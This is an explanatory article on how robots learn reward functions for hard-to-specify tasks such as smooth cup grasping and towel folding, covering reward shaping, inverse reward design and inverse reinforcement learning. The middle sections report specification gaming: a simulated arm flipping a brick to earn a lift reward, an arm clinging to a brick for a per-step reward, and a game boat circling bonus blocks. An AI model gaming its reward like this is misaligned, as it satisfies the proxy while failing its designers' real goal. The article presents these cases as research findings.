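# Teaching Robots What Counts as a Good Grasp or a Good Fold: Learned Rewards for Tasks That Are Hard to Specify

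## What does it mean for a robot to learn what a good grasp or a good fold is?

Robotic manipulation is the part of robotics that deals with handling objects, including grasping, carrying, assembling and folding them. A traditional factory robot repeats movements that an engineer has programmed, which works well as long as the parts always arrive in the same place and the same shape. Robots that must handle more variety usually learn their movements from data, and a learning system needs a standard for judging which movements are better. Sometimes the standard is easy to write down, such as whether a peg is in its hole. For many household tasks, people can easily recognise good work but have no formula for it, so researchers try to have the robot learn the standard from people, in addition to learning the movements. Learning the standard is called reward learning.

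Two tasks will serve as examples. In the first, a robot arm must pick up a cup smoothly, without jerking it, clattering it against the table, or crushing it if it is paper. In the second, a two-armed robot must pull a towel out of a heap and fold it. The French start-up Gobano Robotics says in Popular Science that its machine already does this in an industrial laundry. Cloth is hard for robots because it has no fixed shape. Pushing or pulling a textile changes its shape as well as its position, as Longhini, Wang and colleagues explain in *Unfolding the Literature* (2024), a review of robotic cloth handling. The corners of a heaped towel are also hidden, and the towel never lies the same way twice.

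### Judging without a rule

Most people can see at once which of two towels is better folded. If asked for a rule, they would probably say something like "the corners should meet". But that rule ranks a towel with matching corners and a thick wad in the middle above a flat one whose corners miss by a centimetre, and few people would agree with that ranking.

Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) offers an explanation for the gap, arguing that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one study, summarised in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, passers-by evaluated items of clothing in a row and chose the right-most item far too often, although the experimenters had randomised the positions. No subject named position as a reason, virtually all denied its influence when asked, and they offered other reasons instead. Later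 psychologists disputed how far this generalises, and a shopper's unconscious bias is not quite the same as a laundry worker's skill. But reward learning only requires the weaker claim that people cannot give a *complete* rule, with every criterion and the right weight on each.

There is more direct evidence for the weaker claim. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, showed people pairs of robot attempts at moving toast onto a plate with a spatula, and let them name their own criteria. The annotators used 41 distinct labels over 295 pairs. This somewhat overstates the number of criteria, since one annotator's "speed" may be another's "efficient", but it is still a lot for such a simple task. The criteria also changed as the robot learned to fold shorts. The annotator at first looked at whether each fold happened at all, then commented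 on wrinkles and final alignment once folding had become reliable. A formula based on the early judgements would have missed wrinkles and alignment.

One attempt at the toast might use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula properly but drops the toast. In the same experiments, Torne and colleagues found that people struggle to say which of these is better overall. So people can easily rank attempts at a glance mainly when one result is better in most respects or one flaw clearly dominates.

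The nearest evidence on smoothness comes from *How to Peel with a Knife* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), in which a robot learned to peel vegetables. The thickness of a peel has a clear geometric meaning, so an annotator sorted every half-second of each recording into one of six thickness categories. Continuity, smoothness and visible defects had no such definition, so the annotator gave each whole attempt a single mark for them by eye. Lin and colleagues note that different observers may weight these factors differently. They used one expert with a fixed rubric, which made the labels consistent but also meant that the robot learned one person's idea of a good peel.

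### The vocabulary, at the folding table

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that rates the result, and changes its behavior to get higher numbers. *Part 1* of OpenAI's introductory course on the subject explains the standard terms, all of which have a plain meaning in the towel example.

The **state** is a complete description of the situation, including where every bit of the towel lies and how the arms are moving. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid cup. Describing cloth takes many more, and even then researchers have to approximate. *Robustness without Wrinkles* (2026) represents a cloth about 38 cm square as 64 points with three coordinates each, plus three coordinates for each of two grippers, for a total of 198 numbers.

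The **observation** is what the robot receives, typically camera images and its joint angles. It is partial, because a corner hidden under a fold is part of the state but doesn't appear in the image. To recover the 198 numbers from the image, the same experimenters assumed that each row of the cloth runs straight across its width. When the visible cloth was much shorter than its known length, they treated the missing length as hidden and filled in points behind the visible part. This is reasonable for a single cloth that folds over neatly, but a towel in a heap would violate the assumption.

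An **action** is the next movement, for example a new target position for a gripper. Lin and colleagues' peeling robot receives ten such targets a second. The **policy** is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Textbook notation often writes the policy as a function of the state, but OpenAI acknowledges that in practice the robot has only the observation. A **rollout** is one attempt at the task under a given policy. In towel folding, it lasts from the first tug at the heap until the towel is folded or time runs out. A rollout is also called a trajectory or an episode.

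The **reward function** scores what happens during the rollout, and the **return** is the sum of those scores. Many versions also discount later rewards, so that a towel folded now counts for more than one folded in five minutes. Without discounting, the whole objective fits on one line:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right]$$

Here π is a policy, τ is a rollout that the policy produces, and rₜ is the reward at step t. 𝔼 is an average over many rollouts, needed because towels land differently each time and the policy may involve some randomness. The goal is to choose the policy with the highest expected return.

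The expected return depends only on what the reward function measures. Suppose the robot gets 1 for a folded towel and 0 otherwise. The expected return is then the probability of success, so two policies that each succeed nine times in ten score the same, even if one of them yanks at the cloth and leaves it creased. *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes the system that won the online round of a 2026 garment-folding contest, where the entrant had to work with this kind of reward. It came only at the end of an attempt and was the same for a narrow success as for a comfortable one, so the entrant had to engineer any signal about the steps in between.

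A **value function** predicts the return still to come from the present state if the robot keeps following its current policy. With the 1-or-0 reward, the value of a state is the chance of ending up with a folded towel from there. It might be 0.5 for a tangled towel and 0.9 for one that lies flat. The **advantage** of an action is how much the action changes this prediction. If the robot's chance of success is 0.6, and grasping a particular corner raises it to 0.8, that grasp has an advantage of 0.2. The robot can learn from the advantage well before the fold is complete.

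Researchers can train such a function on real towels. In *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026), an operator used a virtual-reality headset and controller to make a robot arm fold a rectangular towel along its diagonal, and the experimenters fitted a value function to the recorded images. Lower values meant the fold was closer to done, and the function's output dropped sharply towards −1 once the gripper held the cloth and the fold began. Fitting the function was difficult because the operator was clumsy at folding by remote control and often had to recover from a bad move, and because successful attempts often looked much like attempts that ran out of time.

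### Movements, goals and verdicts

A person can teach the towel robot how to move by steering it through the task, usually by remote control. Engineers then train the policy to output the action the person took whenever it receives a similar observation. This is **behaviour cloning**. It uses no reward function, so the robot learns how to act but has no measure of whether its actions achieved anything. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, points out in *What is narrow value learning?* that imitation limits a system to its supervisor's performance. This is a problem for towels because people who fold well by hand often fold poorly through a controller.

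A person can also teach the goal. Engineers fit a **reward model**, a reward function learned from data, and then train the policy to score highly on it. The data may be demonstrations, from which an algorithm infers what the demonstrator was trying to do, although several aims can usually explain the same movements. The data may also be people's choices between pairs of attempts. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made the early case for these comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, giving cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of goals that are hard to express in terms of a robot's sensors. They wanted a method for tasks that people can recognise as done correctly but can't demonstrate, and they trained a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. Shah makes the related point that this approach doesn't inherently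 limit the robot to the teacher's own skill. Someone who could never fold a towel in four seconds can still tell whether a robot has done it well.

Nine years later, *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) still treats copying the demonstrated behaviour, inferring a reward from it, and learning from pairs of attempts as separate methods.

A person may supply even less, only judgments of whether a task is done. A **success classifier** is a model that learns from labelled images to predict whether the task is done. *OHP-RL* (2026) used a small image network as the classifier for three tasks (pressing a bell, pushing a ball, moving a sandbag), and the robot received a reward of 1 when the network classified the task as complete and 0 otherwise. Since a classifier's output can serve as a reward, classifiers and reward models differ partly in scope. A reward model can score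 the whole attempt, whereas this kind of classifier detects when the task is complete.

The difference in scope matters more for the cup than for the towel. Most of what makes a fold good is visible in the folded towel, so a sensitive enough classifier could in principle detect it from a photograph. But a cup looks the same in the gripper whether the arm snatched it or lifted it smoothly, so final images alone give a robot no signal that favors the smooth lift.

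### Distribution shift

All of these methods learn from a limited set of examples and run into **distribution shift**, a difference between the situations in which a system was trained or tested and those it meets later. The problem is clearest in behaviour cloning. Competent people seldom tangle a towel badly, so their demonstrations contain few tangles and few ways out of one. If the cloned policy makes a small error and grips two layers of cloth instead of one, the towel can hang in a way that no demonstration covers. The next movement is then close to a guess, and it tends to carry the towel further from anything in the training data. Cloth makes this worse because small differences in movement can leave a garment in quite different states. *Learning to Fold* reports a similar problem in a contest, where plain cloning was not very robust because the organisers' demonstrations were too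 clean and inflexible.

Yu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *χ0*, studied robots that flatten, fold and hang clothes, and they trace the robots' failures to several mismatches. The demonstrations cover only a small fraction of the ways a task can succeed, and they lack examples of recovery. The robot also takes time to carry out a movement after computing it, so the cloth may have shifted by the time the arm acts. When the researchers added recordings of recoveries from the errors that trained policies make, success rates rose, but so did the number of retries per garment. This fits their diagnosis, since a robot that knows how to recover will try again where it would otherwise have failed. Their broader claim, that such mismatches and not scale alone are the main obstacle to reliable robots, is harder to assess from one family of garment tasks.

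Distribution shift can affect a robot's learned standard of success as well as its learned movements. A success classifier trained only on images of white towels under a laundry's lights may misjudge a striped towel in a dim kitchen. A robot using those judgements as its reward would then be trained towards the wrong result.

### Narrow and ambitious value learning

Value learning means inferring what people want from their behaviour or judgements instead of writing it down. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on comparisons, distinguishes two kinds in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. In the narrow kind, a system learns someone's immediate aims, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. In the ambitious kind, it learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to go on pursuing them after the person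 has died. Shah, in *What is ambitious value learning?*, defines the ambitious project as learning an explicit utility function, a score over outcomes, that captures what humans care about, so that a system which maximises it could do better for people than they could do for themselves. Christiano thinks the ambitious project is very hard, partly because people's answers are often inconsistent and there may be no single fact about what they want. He considers the narrow project fairly tractable, but grants that it may not be enough for machines that plan far better than people do. By narrow value learning, Christiano means learning someone's subgoals, whereas Shah includes anything that produces the wanted behaviour in a limited domain, even plain imitation. Folding a towel well is narrow on either definition, because the robot only needs to learn what people want from a folded towel.

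## Why can a programmer not simply write down the goal?

Folding a towel neatly is a narrow goal, but writing a reward function for it by hand is still difficult. The function would compute a score from numbers describing the towel and the robot's arms, and the first difficulty is getting the right numbers.

### Quantities that no sensor measures

To write a rule about wrinkles or corners, a programmer needs a way to measure the wrinkles or locate the corners, and robots have no sensor for either. In *ALOE*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to fold T-shirts using pictures from cameras on its head and each wrist, plus 32 readings from its own body. Gripping two layers of cloth instead of one can ruin a fold, but none of these inputs gives the number of layers in a gripper.

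The programmer can try to compute the missing quantities from the pictures. Wrinkles cast shadows, so the code might count thin dark lines. But it would then give a striped towel a terrible score however flat it lay, and give a creased white towel a good score in soft light. Finding corners is not much easier. Pieter Abbeel's group at Berkeley had a robot find them by matching each pixel in one photograph to the corresponding spot in another, which gives the towel's shape in three dimensions. Abbeel says in the University of California's *The physics of folding clothes* (2011) that each pair of images took two or three seconds to match, but the robot needed so many viewpoints that finding one corner could take five minutes, and then it had to start again for the next.

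A simulator avoids this problem because it already computes the position of every object, and reward code can read those variables directly. In real settings the same variables are usually noisy, incomplete or unavailable, according to *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to score a robot's progress. This is true even of rigid objects. Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to stack toy bricks in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), and noted that a real robot would need extra equipment just to locate the bricks.

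### A formula for a smooth reach

A robot arm can track the position of its own hand accurately, so the goal of reaching smoothly for a cup seems easy to write as a formula.

A common measure of roughness is **jerk**, the rate of change of acceleration. Bus passengers feel it when the driver brakes suddenly. To penalise jerk, the programmer can square it and add it up over the whole movement:

$$J = \int_0^T \left(\frac{d^3x}{dt^3}\right)^2 dt$$

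Here x is the distance the hand has covered after t seconds, and T is the duration of the reach. Suppose the hand travels a distance D in a straight line, with no speed or acceleration at either end. Calculus then gives the path with the lowest J:

$$x(t) = D\,(10s^3 - 15s^4 + 6s^5), \qquad s = t/T$$

Differentiating this three times gives a jerk of 60D(1 − 6s + 6s²)/T³. Squaring the jerk and adding it up over the reach gives

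$$J = \frac{720\,D^2}{T^5}$$

For a reach of 0.4 m, J is 115.2 if the movement takes one second, 3.6 if it takes two, and about 0.001 if it takes ten. A robot that minimises only this penalty therefore does best by moving towards the cup as slowly as its time limit allows. If it doesn't have to reach the cup, it does best by staying still.

The programmer can fix this by charging for time as well. If w is the weight on jerk and λ is the weight on each second, the total cost is

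$$C(T) = \frac{720\,w D^2}{T^5} + \lambda T$$

Slowing down shrinks the first part and increases the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −3600wD²/T⁶ + λ, equals zero. Solving for T gives the best duration:

$$T = \left(\frac{3600\,w D^2}{\lambda}\right)^{1/6}$$

For the same 0.4 m reach, a ratio w/λ of 0.1 gives about 2.0 seconds and a ratio of 1 gives about 2.9 seconds. The task doesn't determine which ratio is right. Someone picking up a full cup of coffee would probably want the slower reach, and someone clearing empty cups from a table would probably want the faster one. The ratio is also hard to choose by intuition, because its units are seconds to the sixth power per square metre.

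The duration of the reach depends only weakly on the ratio, since a tenfold change lengthens the reach by less than half. The ratios for reaches of one second and four seconds, both of which are plausible, therefore differ by a factor of 4,096. A programmer is unlikely to guess a good value and will have to watch the arm and adjust the number until the movement looks right. The chosen ratio then only records the programmer's judgment of that movement, and it may not suit other reaches. For example, a ratio of 1 also makes a 5 cm reach last about 1.4 seconds, which the programmer may find sluggish.

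The formula also covers only the path of the hand. A hand can reach perfectly smoothly and still crush a paper cup or drop it. A penalty on grip force would protect the cup but encourage a grip so loose that the cup slips, so the programmer would also need a penalty on slipping and would have to balance the two. Each new criterion needs a weight, so five criteria leave four ratios to set. Annotators used 41 labels for moving toast, which would leave up to 40 ratios, or fewer if near-synonyms were merged.

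### Scoring how the shirt gets folded

A programmer can avoid some of these choices by scoring only the final result. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formally defines such a reward as a function from outcomes to numbers, so the desirability of an outcome doesn't depend on how the robot produced it. The paper also treats the designer's true reward as too complex to write down exactly, so the robot optimises an approximation, or **proxy reward**.

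A test of the final state can't distinguish a cup that was snatched from one that was lifted smoothly. A photograph of a folded shirt doesn't show whether the robot hit the table or shook the shirt twenty times while folding it. A designer could count the whole recording as part of the outcome, but then someone has to write rules for the movements too.

Yang and colleagues did write such rules for their T-shirt robot. Their reward has three parts:

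| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The clothes are "neatly folded" | 0 |
| Each step before that | −1 |
| A listed fault occurs, or time runs out | −C<sub>fail</sub> |

The listed faults are closing the gripper on nothing, gripping several layers, shaking the garment repeatedly, starting to fold before flattening it, flattening it again once folding has begun, and hitting the table. The time limit is 10,000 steps. The list includes many faults that a photograph of the finished shirt would not show.

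The numbers are still partly arbitrary, as in the jerk formula. Yang and colleagues set the failure penalty, C<sub>fail</sub>, to the average length of an attempt. If the robot just added up its rewards, failing at once would lose about as many points as a neat fold at average speed, and a slow but neat fold would score worse than an immediate failure. But they also discount later rewards by 1% per step, which caps the total penalty for time at 100 points. An average attempt lasts far more than 100 steps, so immediate failure scores much worse. The reward therefore ranks slow success above quick failure because of how two settings interact, neither of which describes the shirt.

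The words leave even more open than the numbers. "Neatly" doesn't specify how far the edges may miss each other, whether a crease across the chest matters, or whether the sleeves must be hidden. "Repeatedly" doesn't specify how many shakes are too many. Flattening the shirt again counts as a fault, although a person whose fold had gone wrong might sensibly do exactly that. A human fills these gaps. An operator watches the robot during training, stops it when it fails, and often steers it through the rest of the task. Each attempt then gets a label for its outcome, and the label determines the reward. So the programmer wrote an outline of the goal, and people supplied the rest one shirt at a time. (The same word, "neatly", also decides what counts as a success when the researchers test the robot.)

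The arrangement worked to some extent. The robot folded the shirt successfully in 15.0% of attempts after copying the initial demonstrations, and in 58.7% after training with the reward. A fairer comparison is with a policy that copied only the successful parts of the later data, including human corrections, which reached 43.0%. Another policy used the same reward but a value function that scored situations instead of individual movements, and it reached 52.2%. With 60 trials per policy, the standard error is about 6 points, so the gap between the two reward-trained policies could easily be due to chance.

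### Points along the way

If the programmer rewards only the finished fold, a robot that is new to a long task may fail every time and never receive a reward to learn from. Zhang and colleagues explain that a signal at the end shows whether the robot completed the task, but not whether a given movement helped, made no difference or undid earlier work.

Popov and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tested this on the brick task. Their simulated arm had six joints and three fingers, and it had 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. When the reward was 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise, the arm could learn to stack a brick it was already holding. It made no progress on the full task, because random movements almost never pick up a brick and then stack it.

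The researchers therefore added intermediate scores, a technique called **reward shaping**. A reward of 0.25 for lifting the brick taught the arm to grasp, but slowly. Another reward for bringing the fingers near the brick helped it learn to grasp faster, but it did not progress beyond grasping. The arm learned the full task only when the researchers also gave it scores that rose smoothly as the fingers approached the first brick and as the first brick approached the second.

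Earlier designs failed in several unexpected ways. In one case, the arm learned a grasp that earned the grasping reward but made stacking impossible. In another, it held on to the brick and never stacked it. The arm received the grasping reward at every step while it held the brick, and would lose that reward on letting go, before any reward for stacking arrived. Stacking would have earned more in the end, since a stacked brick earned 1 per step against 0.25 for a held one, but a learner that has rarely stacked anything has little evidence of that.

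In the failure that became famous, the arm flipped the brick instead of lifting it. The code checked for a lift by measuring the height of one point on the brick, and Popov and colleagues report that they had chosen the wrong point. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) identifies it as the brick's underside. Turning the brick over raises its underside without lifting the brick off the table, and this earned the reward with much less difficulty than grasping and stacking. Replying to a reader under the LessWrong copy of *Specification gaming*, a co-author explained that the arm received a fixed reward once the underside was more than 3 cm up, so it had no reason to put the upside-down brick on top of the other one. Popular accounts often mistakenly describe a reward that grows with the height of the underside.

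The brick was only simulated, and the researchers noticed the mistake and fixed it. Their trained policies later stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions. But they could not have discovered the flip from the scores alone. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller rule would also require the brick's top to be above its bottom and its underside to line up with the top of the other brick, and that it is easy to forget one such condition. They add that a better learning algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one misses, so a rule that has worked for years can fail when the robot improves. Learned rewards can have loopholes too, so this is as much a reason for caution about rewards in general as an argument for learning them.

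Popov and colleagues also found a way to teach the task without intermediate scores. They started some attempts partway through, at points along the path of an arm that could already do the task. An arm that is still learning will sometimes stack the brick by chance if it starts with the brick nearly in place, so the reward for stacked bricks was enough to teach the whole task. Training took about a million steps, or less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. But the method needs a working policy or a human demonstrator to supply the starting points.

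### Guidance that leaves the best policy alone

There is a kind of shaping that avoids the worst of these problems. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add without changing which policy is best. Their answer was to give every state s a number Φ(s), called its **potential**, and to reward each move from a state s to a state s′ by the change in potential:

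$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The symbol a is the action, and the discount factor γ is a number up to 1 that shrinks the reward at each later step. Suppose there is no discounting, and a crumpled towel has a potential of 0.2 and a flat one 0.6. The robot then gains 0.4 by flattening the towel and loses 0.4 by crumpling it again, so repeating the cycle gains it nothing. With an ordinary bonus of 0.4 for each flattening, it could collect reward endlessly. Something similar happened in the video game Coast Runners, which Krakovna and colleagues also describe. The designers gave a boat extra points for hitting green blocks along a race track, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks instead of finishing the race.

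The proof is short. Over a whole attempt, the potentials of all the states in between cancel out, and the total extra reward is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The robot can't change the state it starts in, so the last term is the same for every policy. If the designer also sets the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends, the other term disappears. Every policy's total then changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the reward, can make a worse policy score highest in some environments. The designer would need to know more about the environment to rule this out.

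If Popov and colleagues had turned their grasping reward into a potential, the arm would have received 0.25 once for holding the brick instead of at every step, so it would have gained nothing more by never letting go. Flipping the brick would still have earned 0.25 at first, which might have misled the arm early in training. But the arm would have lost that reward by the end of the episode, so flipping could never have become the best policy.

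Potentials don't help with the other difficulties. They guarantee only that the best policy for the written reward stays the best. If that reward depends only on whether the corners match, then with good shaping the robot will learn more quickly to produce a towel with matching corners and a wad in the middle. The designer also has to compute the potential, which means measuring how close a heap of cloth is to a folded towel.

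### Folding towels without any reward

Engineers can sometimes avoid writing a reward at all. In *Cloth grasp point detection based on multiple-view geometric cues* (2010), Maitin-Shepard, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues from Abbeel's group programmed the PR2, a general-purpose two-armed robot, to fold towels it had never seen. The robot found corners from their geometry, so the towel's colour and pattern made little difference. It picked up a towel dropped at random on a table, looked for its corners, changing its grip several times, and then folded the towel and placed it on a stack. It succeeded in all 50 trials with single towels and also folded a pile of five.

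None of the steps required a score for neatness. A rectangular towel held by two neighbouring corners hangs nearly flat, and a fixed series of movements can fold it with its edges roughly together. The engineers built their knowledge of what makes a good fold into the procedure, so the robot only had to determine geometrical facts, such as whether a point on the cloth was a corner.

It was very slow, however. WGBH's *Robots are really bad at folding towels* (2015) reports a time of 20 minutes per towel, which the group eventually cut to a minute and a half. Even then, the robot could fail on a bundled-up sock or an inside-out onesie. Abbeel's group also developed a simpler method for other garments. The robot held up a garment and looked only at its lowest point when holding it with one gripper, or its outline when holding it with two. It compared these with a model of how each type of garment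 hangs, and changed its grip until only one explanation fit. This method was more general, but engineers still had to list the garments and specify how to fold each one. An engineered procedure might suit a laundry that handles only rectangular towels, if it were fast enough, but a household robot would need a new procedure for almost everything in the basket.

### Letting a language model write the code

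A language model can do some of the trial and error involved in writing reward code. The best-known example is Eureka (Ma et al., 2024). The language model receives the simulator's code and a description of the task, and writes several candidate reward functions. The system trains a policy on each one in simulation, and the language model uses the results to write better versions. Because its training data includes a lot of text about household tasks, a language model may also suggest criteria that a programmer would forget.

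Zhang and colleagues' survey, which covers Eureka and similar work up to 2026, finds that having a language model write the reward code can be highly effective when the simulator gives direct access to the relevant state. This approach is less suitable for open-ended physical scenes, and a generated reward is only as reliable as its code and the variables available to it. If the simulator has no variable for wrinkles, the language model has the same difficulty writing a reward for them as a programmer would.

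The robot needs the reward only during training, so it could train on simulated cloth, where the program can read the position of every fold, and then work on real cloth using its cameras. Whether this succeeds depends on how closely simulated cloth behaves like real cloth (the problem of distribution shift). Even with a perfect simulator, the reward must still specify how much a wrinkle matters compared with a crooked edge. A language model can choose that weight, but a person still has to look at the result and decide whether it is good.

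### Treating the written goal as evidence

Everything so far assumes that the robot takes the written reward literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot should instead treat the reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. Designers write a reward with certain situations in mind and check that it produces good behaviour there. The reward is therefore good evidence of what they want in those situations, but much weaker evidence of what they want in others.

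A programmer might test the rule "the corners should meet" only on thin tea towels, which always lie flat once their corners match. On these towels, adding "and the towel should be flat" to the rule would not change the robot's behaviour. A robot that knows which towels the programmer used should therefore treat both versions of the rule as equally likely to be the real goal. When it folds a thick bath towel, which may not lie flat even when its corners meet, it can choose a fold that does well under both.

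The mathematics follows the same idea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe each attempt by a list of features, such as how many steps the robot spends on grass, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Let w̃ be the weights that the designer wrote down, w a candidate for the weights the designer really meant, and M̃ the training environment. The probability of each candidate is

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\,P(w)$$

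Here φ̃ is the average list of features the robot produces when it follows the written reward in training, so w<sup>⊤</sup>φ̃ is the candidate's score for that behaviour. The number β is how competent the designer is, and P(w) is how plausible the candidate was beforehand. The term Z̃(w) adds up the corresponding scores for all the other rewards the designer could have written. A candidate therefore becomes likely if the written reward would have been a good choice for someone who wanted what the candidate describes.

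The researchers tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The training maps contained only dirt, grass and the target, and the designer's reward ignored lava. The test maps were 5% lava, and a robot that took the reward literally could drive straight through it. The training maps gave the robot using inverse reward design no information about lava, so reward functions that penalised lava heavily were as likely as ones that didn't. The robot sampled likely reward functions, planned for the worst of them, and went around the lava. The method avoided lava reliably in the simple versions of the task. It did less well in a harder version, where a classifier sorted the terrain into dirt, grass or target before the reward was applied. In that version, the robot had to find a weighted sum of raw sensor readings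 that matched behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, and estimate how uncertain that sum was.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. They suggest having it ask the designer when it is unsure, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed this into a method in which the designer answers questions about candidate rewards. For folding towels, a more serious limitation is that the candidates must include one close to the real goal. If none of the features describes flatness, no set of weights can express a preference for flat towels, so the robot can't consider the possibility that flatness matters.

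In one of their approximations, the robot works out how it would behave in training under the written reward, treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it, and infers the goal from it. If a person can show the robot how to fold a towel, the same kind of inference can start from that real demonstration, without a written reward.

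## Can a robot work out the goal from watching people do the task?

**Inverse reinforcement learning** starts with behaviour, such as recordings of a person folding towels, and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that scores highly on it. This is useful because a person who can't write down what makes a fold good can still fold a few dozen towels. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) said that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently write a reward function for driving well.

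### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that the demonstrator behaves optimally and asked which reward functions would make that behaviour the best available. Two of their three algorithms require the demonstrator's action in every state. The third uses a limited set of recorded demonstrations, which is closer to what a robot gets.

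Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let V(s) be the value of state s if the demonstrator carries on as observed. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the test that a candidate reward has to pass. For every state s and every alternative action a,

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\,V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,V(s')$$

Here π(s) is the action the demonstrator takes in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The demonstrator's action must therefore lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. If someone always flattens a crumpled towel before folding it, a candidate reward satisfies this condition only if it makes a flat towel at least as valuable as a lumpy, half-folded one.

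A reward for towels without wrinkles could pass this test. But a reward of zero everywhere also passes, because every state then has the same value, which makes the two sides equal. Any other constant reward passes too if all attempts last the same time. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. Among the rewards that pass, they chose one that makes the observed behaviour score higher than the alternatives by the largest margin. This rules out constant rewards, but the reward with the largest margin may not match the demonstrator's real goal.

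### Matching the demonstrator's averages

Abbeel and Ng found a way to perform as well as the demonstrator without settling which reward is right. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). For a towel, the features might be the number of wrinkles, the gap between the edges and the time taken. The discounted totals that a policy π produces on average are its **feature expectations**:

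$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\right]$$

The expected return is then w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same return whatever the weights are, so a robot that matches the demonstrator's averages does equally well by the demonstrator's own unknown standard. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with any policy and measure its feature expectations.
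2. Find the weights, within a size limit, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and add it to the collection.
4. Repeat until no choice of weights gives the demonstrator a margin above a small tolerance ε.

At that point, at least one policy in the collection comes within ε of the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop stops after a limited number of rounds, but they acknowledge that it may never recover the true reward. The designer can inspect the policies and choose one, or the robot can pick one at random at the start of each attempt, with probabilities that make its averages match the demonstrator's.

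With the random mixture, a robot can match the averages of a demonstrator who leaves two wrinkles and takes 30 seconds by folding half its towels in 10 seconds with four wrinkles and the other half in 50 seconds with none. If the reward is a weighted sum of wrinkles and seconds, the two are equally good. A laundry's customers would probably prefer the demonstrator's towels, since they may tolerate two wrinkles but send back a towel with four. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the list of features, which someone still has to write, captures what customers care about.

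### Better attempts are more likely

Real demonstrators make mistakes, and sometimes no reward except a degenerate one makes everything they did optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed instead that people tend to choose better attempts but sometimes choose worse ones. If R(τ) is the total reward of an attempt τ, its probability is

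$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp(R(\tau))}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(R(\tau'))$$

The sum Z runs over all possible attempts and makes the probabilities add up to one. Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution is spread. Among all the distributions that match the demonstrator's feature averages, this one has the most entropy, so it doesn't favour any attempt more than the averages require. (The formula is exact when each action has a predictable result, and Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation when it doesn't.)

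A small example shows how the fitting works. Suppose there are only two ways to fold a towel:

| Attempt | Wrinkles left | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Flatten the towel, then fold it | 1 | 20 seconds |
| Fold it at once | 3 | 10 seconds |

The learning algorithm might start with a guess that each wrinkle lowers the reward by 0.5 points and time has no effect. The total rewards are then −0.5 for flattening first and −1.5 for the alternative. Their exponentials are about 0.61 and 0.22, so the model gives flattening first a probability of 0.61/(0.61 + 0.22), or 0.73. If the demonstrator flattened first in nine recordings out of ten, the recordings average 1.2 wrinkles, while the model predicts 1.54. The difference between these averages is the gradient of the model's fit to the data, and the algorithm uses it to adjust the wrinkle penalty. Because the model predicts too many wrinkles, the algorithm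 raises the penalty until the averages agree, at about 1.1 points per wrinkle.

Other rewards fit the data equally well, because the first attempt only has to score about 2.2 points more than the second (exp(2.2) is about 9). A penalty of 2.1 per wrinkle and 0.2 per second also gives a difference of 2.2. So does a reward that ignores wrinkles and gives a bonus of 0.22 for every second taken, which would describe someone who enjoys folding slowly. More recordings of the same two attempts would not show which reward is right. If the demonstrator had flattened first every time, the best-fitting penalty would be infinite, so engineers usually limit the size of the weights.

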